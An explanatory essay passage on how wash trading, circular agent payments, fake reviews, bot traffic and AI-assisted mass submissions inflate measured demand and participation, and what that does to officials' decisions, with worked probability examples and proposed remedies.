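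*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a much lower figure, a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets. Its rule flags only wallets that trade with themselves and pairs that quickly swap sides, so the figure is a lower bound. A median across markets also doesn't measure the share of total volume that is wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues found no wash trading in over 90% of markets, so their median would be zero, although a quarter of total volume looked false.

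Researchers who study prices may want to remove only the worst cases. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) drops purchases by wallets that trade mostly with a few partners. It squares each partner's share of a wallet's volume, adds the squares and excludes the wallet's purchases if the total is 0.5 or more. Each account in the circle of four has two equal partners and scores exactly 0.5, so the filter catches it. Ten colluding wallets that all trade equally with one another would each score 0.11 and pass.

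### Digits and round numbers

Many exchanges don't publish who traded with whom, which rules out searching for loops or clusters. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead examines the sizes of 448 million trades on 29 cryptocurrency exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a New York licence with strict compliance rules, and the paper calls the other 26 unregulated.

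They checked each exchange's trades for three patterns found in honest markets. Under Benford's law, the first digit of a trade size is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of sizes should start with 1 and under 5% with 9. People also favour round amounts, so trades should cluster at sizes such as 0.5 bitcoin. Among very large trades, frequency should fall at a predictable rate as size increases. The regulated exchanges passed every test. The better-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20% of the tests, and the lesser-known ones failed more than 60%.

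Failing a test doesn't show how much volume is false, so Cong and colleagues used round numbers to estimate it. They assumed that wash traders use programs that generate unrounded sizes, and that the ratio of unrounded to round volume among honest traders is the same everywhere. Suppose honest exchanges have $70 of unrounded trades for every $30 of round ones. Another exchange reports $1,000 of trading, of which only $60 is round. Its honest unrounded volume should be about $140, which leaves $800, or 80%, as suspected wash trading. (The paper fits the ratio by regression, but the logic is the same.)

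By this method, wash trades averaged over 70% of volume on unregulated exchanges, or about 61% after adjusting for differences such as an exchange's age and web traffic. When two regulated exchanges were used to predict the third, the estimate was under 5%, which is reassuring but rests on only three exchanges. Binance, Huobi and OKEx passed nearly all the pattern tests, yet their estimated wash share still averaged above 50%. They may have had wash trading that the other tests missed, or a larger amount of legitimate algorithmic trading.

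That second possibility matters more now that ordinary customers can use agents to trade. An agent told to keep 5% of a portfolio in bitcoin will buy an unrounded amount. If honest trading on the invented exchange were 90% unrounded, its $60 of round trades would imply $600 of honest volume, and the wash estimate would fall from 80% to 40%. An operator could also defeat the method by telling its agents to choose round sizes.

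### Bots with real money at stake

Automated traders account for most trading on Polymarket, but estimates of their number differ. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* examined all 2.3 million wallets that had traded there by August 2026. About 0.5% placed orders in every hour of the day, and these wallets made more than 60% of trades. A Bloomberg analysis put bots at 5% of wallets and 75% of volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Bitquery's definition requires trading around the clock, so it probably leaves out bots that run only during football matches.

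Typical users trade far less than the wallets that trade around the clock. Pew Research Center studied 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026 and found that the median account made 46 trades. Bitquery's figures imply that the round-the-clock wallets have made an average of about 86,000 trades each.

ChainCatcher points out that the measured bot share of Polymarket's volume includes people's money, since some tools automatically copy successful traders for customers who can't program. Subtracting the 75% bot share therefore doesn't isolate human demand. The remaining 25% excludes these customers' trades and may include wash trading.

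Outsiders can compare exchanges only on the data each one makes public. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) counted each trade once, because counting both the buyer's and the seller's side doubles the total. From January 2024 to March 2026, it found $28.4 billion of trading on Polymarket, $24.4 billion on Kalshi and $23.2 billion on a smaller rival, Opinion. Polymarket had 2.39 million active wallets and Opinion had 247,000, so Opinion's volume per wallet was about eight times as high. Professional traders could explain the difference, but it is a good reason to check for wash trading. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Kalshi, because its public trade records don't identify users. Kalshi could count its users itself, because it verifies their identities.

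### Payments between AI agents

Several firms also publish totals of payments made by agents as evidence of a new economy. Visa distinguishes two kinds of payment. In one, an agent books a flight or orders groceries for a person, usually by card. In the other, software pays other software tiny amounts for data or computing. Most public figures cover only the second kind, because many of those payments use x402, a protocol that records each one on a blockchain. A low x402 total therefore doesn't show that few people shop through agents.

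The usual signs of wash trading are little help in judging agent payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, point out that honest agents also pay at all hours, send identical small amounts and often draw on one company's funds. They argue that the one test that still works is whether the money reaches somebody outside the group that sent it. They applied it to 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, over 280 days to June 2026.

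| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a fully closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To a wallet linked to the payer's, in a group that isn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

One operator's 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded those wallets. Intermediaries pay the network fees, so the person creating false payments pays almost nothing. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the intermediaries about $356,000.

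Ling and colleagues conclude that between $188,000 and $20.3 million of the $44.1 million total was independent demand. The lower figure counts only money that reached a service in a public catalogue, and the upper one excludes only payments that provably went in circles. Narrowing the range would require guessing who owns the wallets. Their summary is less careful when it describes 85% of payments as operators "settling among their own addresses", because they accept elsewhere that a linked group may be a platform with many real customers.

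Other adjusted totals disagree because they remove different things. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* describes a 30-day period for which one report claimed $24 million. The data firm Allium counted about $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after removing wash trades. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers payments of the same technical type on five blockchains in August.

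| Source | Raw value | Adjusted value | What the adjustment removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, 280 days | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million | Provably circular payments |
| Allium, 30 days | About $3 million | About $1.6 million | Suspected wash trades |
| Bitquery, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million | One service that moves money between blockchains |

Even Bitquery's $317 million includes shop payments and deposits to a trading venue. Agent-sized payments made up 71% of all payments by number but very little of the money, and two repeating relationships accounted for 83% of these small payments. Bitquery's estimate of about $57,000 for the agents' total on Base and Polygon seems too low. One loop on Polygon accounts for that much by itself, and the busiest wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each in 52 days, or roughly $90,000 in total.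 The ledger also can't show whether a paying program uses AI.

Adjusted figures are hard to check if the filtering rules are secret. Visa reports 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15 million up to April 2026, excluding what the data firm Artemis suspected was wash or test activity. According to Four Pillars, Artemis had classed an average of 64% of transactions as "gamed" between November and February, but doesn't publish its detailed rules because operators could use them to avoid detection. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy prevents anyone outside Artemis from estimating the method's error rates.

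### Reviews, advertisements and music streams

Sellers can also refund buyers outside a marketplace, so its records don't show that the money was returned. In 2019 and 2020, the economists Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio joined Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the products on offer. A recruit bought the product, left a five-star review and got the money back outside Amazon. The reviewers were real people and Amazon recorded their purchases as genuine, but sellers had paid for their opinions. Ratings rose while sellers were recruiting. Afterwards, ratings fell and one-star reviews increased, which suggests that the fake reviews had misled later buyers.

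Recruited reviewers often review several sellers' products, so the researchers later used networks of shared reviewers to identify products with bought reviews. The approach resembles the Columbia method in judging an account by its connections. Amazon reported blocking more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but this figure, like other removal counts, doesn't measure how many remained.

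The basic unit in advertising is a view by a person. The Media Rating Council, which sets US standards for measuring audiences, divides invalid traffic into two classes, neither of which requires an intention to defraud. General invalid traffic is what routine filters can catch, such as declared crawlers and visits from known data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis to find, and includes hijacked devices and bots that imitate people.

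The research firm Adalytics tested bot filters in 2025 using web archives whose crawlers record the pages they load. The crawlers are bots, so every advertisement in their records had been shown to a bot. Adalytics found many, including some from brands that paid for bot filtering. DoubleVerify, one of the filtering firms, replied that it removes such views before billing advertisers, and sued Adalytics. The test cannot show whether advertisers paid for those views.

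Advertisement views and sales need separate counts, because a shopping agent sent by a real buyer can produce an invalid view and a genuine sale. When the agent loads a page with an advertisement, no person sees it, so the view is invalid. If the agent then buys a kettle with its owner's money, the sale is genuine. Suppose people make 980 visits to a shop and buy ten kettles, while agents make 20 visits and buy five, and each visit loads one advertisement. Discarding all agent traffic would remove a third of the shop's sales from its records, while keeping it all would mean charging advertisers for 20 views in which no person saw the advertisement.

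It is unclear how common such visits are. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes HUMAN Security's chief executive as attributing about 2% of observed traffic to agents. That may be a misstatement of the company's figure for agents' share of AI-driven traffic, 1.7%, as a share of all observed traffic.

Fake demand can earn royalties on music streaming services. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. According to the indictment, Smith once calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play 636 songs a day, or 661,440 streams a day altogether. At half a cent per stream, they would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. If the streams were spread over 100,000 songs, each song would get fewer than seven plays a day, so none would stand out. Each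 account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs, and the profit would come from a royalty pool shared with other musicians.

The streaming service Deezer checks for both AI-generated music and fraudulent streams. It reported that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. The gap is too large to ignore, but both figures depend on Deezer's own detection, and some streams of AI-generated songs may come from real people who enjoy them.

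### Social media sentiment as a market signal

Investors also buy data on what people write about companies. Akimitsu and Hounyo studied whether the mix of people posting affects how useful that data is. Their full dataset has 471,880 observations, each covering one US-listed stock in one quarter between 2010 and 2024. Their main analysis starts in 2018.

The paper's model has three kinds of contributor. Specialists post repeatedly and know something about the company. Attention-driven users post once, mixing some information with a passing fad. Bots post repeatedly and add no information. The paper estimates the share of repeat posters from the number of distinct accounts per tweet, since 100 tweets from 70 accounts must include more repeat posting than 100 tweets from 95. It estimates the fad from the part of the daily swings in sentiment that doesn't shrink when more people tweet, because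 a larger number of tweets averages out random differences between them but not a shared fad.

Feeds about foreign companies were less reliable. Noisier sentiment preceded larger stock losses in the next quarter 78% of the time for domestic companies, but only 48% of the time, about chance, for foreign ones. Among the stocks with the most informed trading, repeat posters made up an estimated 17.0% for foreign companies and 14.5% for domestic ones. The fad component also varied about 15% more for foreign companies. Akimitsu and Hounyo suggest that the investors who know a foreign company best live in its home country and seldom post about it in English.

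The results are weaker evidence about bots. Specialists and bots both post repeatedly, so a higher share of repeat posters could mean more expertise or more automation. Noisy sentiment also predicted losses only in estimates that did not account for how much the stock's price had been moving. An investor could reasonably give less weight to sentiment about foreign companies, but couldn't use these estimates to filter bots out of a feed.

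## What inflated participation does to policy decisions

A council has to decide whether to approve new flats even if it distrusts the comments it receives. Inflated participation can lead officials to believe in support that doesn't exist, or to discount support that does. Staff may spend so long on messages that other work suffers. Officials and neighbours may also dismiss real people as bots.

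### How cheap campaigns weaken a surge

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a proposal faces broad opposition. If it does, a surge of hostile messages has an 80% chance of arriving. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. When a surge arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of broad opposition:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 77%

Now suppose cheap campaigns make a surge 70% likely even without broad opposition. The same calculation then puts the probability of broad opposition after a surge at 0.24 / 0.73, or 33%, so the official learns almost nothing from the surge. If AI also made a surge certain whenever opposition was broad, the figure would rise only to 38%. The absence of a surge is less informative too, because it now lowers the probability only to 22%, where before it lowered it to 9%.

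Over 100 such proposals, 30 face broad opposition. Say the official drops a proposal whenever she thinks broad opposition is more likely than not:

| | Dropped without broad opposition | Kept despite broad opposition | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap campaigns | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| After, if she still trusts surges | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| After, if she adjusts and ignores surges | 0 | 30 | 30 |

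The official is right to adjust, because it prevents 25 mistakes. But in 24 of the 30 cases, she now overrules real opponents whom she would once have heard. A fake campaign can therefore damage decisions whether officials trust the surge and are misled, or ignore it and overrule real opponents.

### Belief in false support

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether AI-written letters could pass as constituents' mail, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply. They assumed a busy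 office wouldn't answer an obviously robotic letter.

The reply rate was only two percentage points lower for the AI letters than for human-written ones. The rates were nearly the same on gun control and health. AI letters had a slightly higher rate on education, though that difference could be chance, and a rate about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some AI letters contained errors, such as one in which a "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

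Today's models make far fewer such slips, so the experiment probably understates how well AI letters would pass as human-written now. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because a reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, not that anyone changed their view of public opinion. Each legislator also received only four or five letters, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a surge. The South Coast vote followed 20,000 disputed emails, but the timing alone doesn't show that the emails changed the outcome. A better test would be to show officials randomly assigned message totals, then ask how much support they think a proposal has and how they would vote.

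### Doubt about real support

The evidence that officials discount real support comes mostly from how public bodies respond to suspected AI text. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, report that German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches. Japanese authorities also blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan. These measures save time, but the paper did not measure how many real people they shut out.

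RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes a campaign to save a go-kart track whose lease was under threat. The operators appealed for help on social media, and their supporters used AI to produce 3,682 submissions, nearly all in favour of the track. An official who threw out AI-written text would have ignored a real community, but counting the submissions would have shown only that the track had many fans, not how many of them lived nearby.

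Dylan Plummer, who campaigned with the Sierra Club for the South Coast rules, told Planning Magazine that AI comments will make all comments less credible and that new safeguards will discourage people from taking part. Both effects are plausible, but these are predictions rather than measurements.

### Overloaded staff

Overload is better documented. Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a government service. They used language models to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, then checked the results by hand. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met their criteria, and a government source had blamed AI in 58 of those.

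Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in court cases in 2025 to AI, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Limiting each person to one submission would not make such letters shorter.

The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused. InternetUA reports that most of the 84 cases were roughly flat until 2022 and then accelerated. But only 25 have figures over time, and some of those started rising before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far.

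Estimates from staff and campaigners are rougher still. According to InternetUA, a senior caseworker for a British Labour MP said half the emails her office receives involve AI. That is one person's impression, and some of those emails presumably come from constituents who need help.

The go-kart operator boasted that the submissions contained 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. Reading that many words takes about 24 hours at an ordinary speed, but 45 days would be realistic if staff spent five or six minutes logging and summarising each submission. The number of submissions can therefore matter more to a council's workload than their length, at least when they are as short as these, which averaged 94 words.

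### The surge in US financial complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about US banks, lenders and credit bureaus, the firms that keep records of people's debts. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold increase in complaints by September 2026 and attributes it to ordinary people using AI, not fraud. InternetUA reports the same increase from 2022 to 2025, so September 2026 is probably when the story appeared, not when the count ended.

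The primary figures are in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026):

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

The 2025 complaint total is 4.0 times the 2023 total and 6.7 times the 2021 total, which is consistent with a fivefold rise since 2022. Complaints about credit reporting made up 88% of the 2025 total and about 90% of the growth since 2019. They multiplied by about 38 in those six years, while all other complaints roughly quadrupled.

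These are complaints, not people. Someone with the same error on file at all three national credit bureaus could file three.

Chen attributes the explanation that AI helps ordinary people complain to research by Schmitz, but Schmitz and colleagues state that their method doesn't support causal claims. The CFPB also blames AI, but says it helps "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. Neither explanation accounts for the whole rise, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

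The rise in complaints has several other possible causes. The CFPB also blames credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records, and influencers who encourage complaints, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes TikTok videos that urged people to file for a share of a nonexistent settlement. EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026) reports that a Guardian analysis links some of the rise to firms whose enforcement cases the CFPB had dropped.

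Regional differences suggest that access to AI wasn't the main cause. In 2025 the CFPB received about 4,800 complaints per 100,000 residents in Georgia and about 220 per 100,000 in Vermont, even though people in both states can use the same chatbots. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* found that complaints copied from templates were more than ten times as common as average in some ZIP codes in Texas, Florida and Georgia. The blog attributes them to "credit washing", in which people try to get debts they really owe deleted by disputing them. Copying a template doesn't require AI. But places where more people have damaged credit would also produce more honest complaints, so the regional differences don't prove fraud.

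Companies' responses also don't show whether the people named in the complaints wrote or authorised them. Companies confirmed that the named person was a customer in about 5.4 million of the 6.0 million complaints they received, so most of the names were real. They returned about 533,000, or 9%, as suspected fraud or the work of an unauthorised third party. One credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, so either it rejects complaints too readily or the others hardly check.

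AI probably contributed to the surge, but these figures don't show how much. The CFPB could learn more from a sender check like the one described for public comments, with an added question about AI.

### Noise or access long denied

A surge in requests can also mean that more people are asking for something they were already entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston that increased reports by 33%, presumably because it made reporting a broken streetlight easier. They also point out that governments often budget on the assumption that many eligible people won't claim. The UK, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up.

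Georgetown Law makes a similar argument about US federal courts. A study of 1,600 filings by people without lawyers estimated that the share of AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the study relied on AI-detection software and overlooked other causes, such as the economy. It adds that AI is the only legal help many of these people can afford. Even if that is true, courts still need enough staff to read the filings.

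One way to separate noise from unmet need is to check how often the additional cases succeed. If they succeed as often as earlier cases did, the new claims were probably just as good. If almost none succeed, most of the increase is noise.

ProPublica reports that consumers filed over 2.3 million credit reporting complaints in 2024 and that more than half led to relief, such as a corrected record. In 2025, companies reported relief in 40% of the 5.3 million they received. Complaints that led to relief rose from at least 1.15 million to about 2.1 million, which suggests that roughly a third of the additional complaints succeeded. The figures come from two sources that count slightly different sets of complaints, so this estimate is imprecise. Relief also doesn't prove that a record was wrong, since a credit bureau may delete a genuine debt to close a case. Still, the increase is hard to dismiss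 entirely as noise.

The CFPB has responded mainly by making complaints harder to file. In February 2026 it added warnings telling people to dispute errors with the credit bureau first, and began requiring them to agree to statements about their eligibility. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, calls these statements "onerous and legally dubious". American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports another concern, that limiting the number of complaints from one internet address would hurt people who file from a library.

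In August the CFPB said it would stop publishing the text of complaints because it was concerned that they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Outsiders can no longer check new complaints for a shared template, which can be evidence of fraud, or for genuine grievances that point to an emerging problem at a bank.

### Real people taken for bots

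People who suspect that an account is a bot usually leave no record of their suspicion. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, found a partial record in the query logs of Botometer, the bot-scoring tool discussed earlier. The logs cover September 2020 to June 2023. Elmas removed researchers' bulk searches, which left about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 Twitter accounts.

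People mostly checked established accounts. The median checked account was about four years old and had 591 followers, compared with two years and 154 followers for Twitter accounts in general. People checked political, promotional and cryptocurrency accounts more often than the number of such accounts would predict, and fan accounts less often. A default username ending in a long number, which many people consider typical of a bot, made almost no difference.

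Most checks did not produce a bot-like score. About 32% of checked accounts scored 0.2 or below, which users normally read as human, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or above. Users could say after a check what they thought the account was, and 62% of the 5,710 responses were "human". People who explained that answer mostly said the account was theirs or that they knew its owner.

Suspicion was more accurate when several people shared it. Elmas looked at 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. Their median score was 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts. By August 2026, Twitter, now X, had suspended 22% of the 801, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. These figures support Elmas's conclusion that public suspicion reflects real signs of automation, but some of the suspensions may have happened because people reported the accounts they suspected.

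People can also come to suspect the same accounts after a political dispute. In October 2022 Elon Musk asked his followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine, then blamed a "bot attack" when the vote went against it. Later that month, bot checks concentrated on Ukrainian-language and Russian-language political accounts. One belonged to Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president who had publicly opposed the plan.

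The logs record checks rather than accusations, and they don't show whether anyone stopped listening after a check. They also end before AI agents became common. Elmas cites a 2024 study by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, which found that Twitter users increasingly called people bots to discredit them in political arguments. Such accusations are closer to the harm, though the study doesn't show that they persuaded officials.

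Warnings about bots might make people trust real speakers less. If a warning raises a reader's estimate of the share of bots in a forum from 5% to 30%, and she can't tell bots from people, her confidence that any given speaker is real falls from 95% to 70%. Labels on individual posts may work differently. In an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), marking some posts as AI-generated made those posts seem less authentic and nearby unlabelled posts seem more authentic. Labels could therefore protect real speakers, but they could also make unlabelled AI posts more convincing.

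### Four alternatives to counting messages

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh arguments, not totals | Facts, reasons and anonymity | The headcount, and most signs of how strongly people feel |
| Survey a random sample | A representative headcount | Rare local knowledge, and the effort that volunteers make |
| Convene randomly selected citizens | The considered views of a cross-section | Speed, precision and mass participation |
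| Require verification | Open participation, with each person counted about once | People who can't or won't verify |

If the council weighs arguments and ignores totals, forty versions of the drain objection have the same weight as one. Agents can still invent forty different objections, and staff would have to check each one. Some US agencies now use AI to sort comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that labels each commenter as for, against or neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Adding up those labels would bring back the totals this approach tries to avoid. A tool that grouped comments by the facts they assert would be more useful.

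Agents can't volunteer for a survey that invites a random sample of people by post, but online panels have the contamination problems described earlier. A few hundred answers are enough for a fair estimate if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

The survey can miss the people who care most. Suppose the town has 20,000 adults, of whom 120 live on the street where the flats would go. A random sample of 400 would include two or three of them. If all 120 were fiercely opposed and 55% of everybody else were mildly in favour, the survey would show a small majority for the flats and almost no sign of the street's opposition. Comments from volunteers would probably be mostly against the flats. The survey reflects how many people are on each side, while the comments reflect how strongly some of them feel, and the council has to decide how much weight to give strong objections relative to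 mild approval.

Asking respondents how strongly they feel helps a little, but ticking "very strongly" takes no effort. The council could instead give each respondent ten points to divide among several decisions, so that giving more points to the flats leaves fewer for the library. It could also survey every adult in the street's 120 households, report their answers separately and give them their proper weight in the town's total.

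Kreps and Kriner recommend district polls and more town meetings. Attending a meeting still takes an evening, so turnout gives some evidence of how much people care. But meetings favour people with free evenings and the older homeowners who already dominate public hearings.

A citizens' panel brings together a few dozen or more people, chosen by lot and balanced for characteristics such as age and sex, to hear evidence and make recommendations. Members meet in person, so an operator can't fill the seats with agents. Unlike most survey respondents, they also have time to learn about the drain.

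Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a chair. In 2017 it recommended ending the constitutional restrictions on abortion, and about 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. But in 2018 organisers also discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts instead of random selection.

A 99-member panel's vote is a poor measure of public opinion because sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. Many people also decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. Residents of the affected street can testify, but most will have no vote. Because of their cost, panels are better suited to a town's ten-year housing plan than to one row of flats.

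Requiring verification keeps participation open to anyone who wants to comment and can pass the check. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services because it lets governments limit how often each person submits. They also warn that added friction deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

In the earlier example, suppose verification cuts the chance of a surge without broad opposition from 70% to 20%, but also deters enough real people to cut the chance of a surge with broad opposition from 80% to 60%. A surge then raises the official's belief that there is broad opposition from 30% to 56%, well above the 33% it would reach without verification but well short of the original 77%.

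Verifying that 300 comments came from 300 people may not show how strongly those people feel, because a comment takes less effort to write than it used to.
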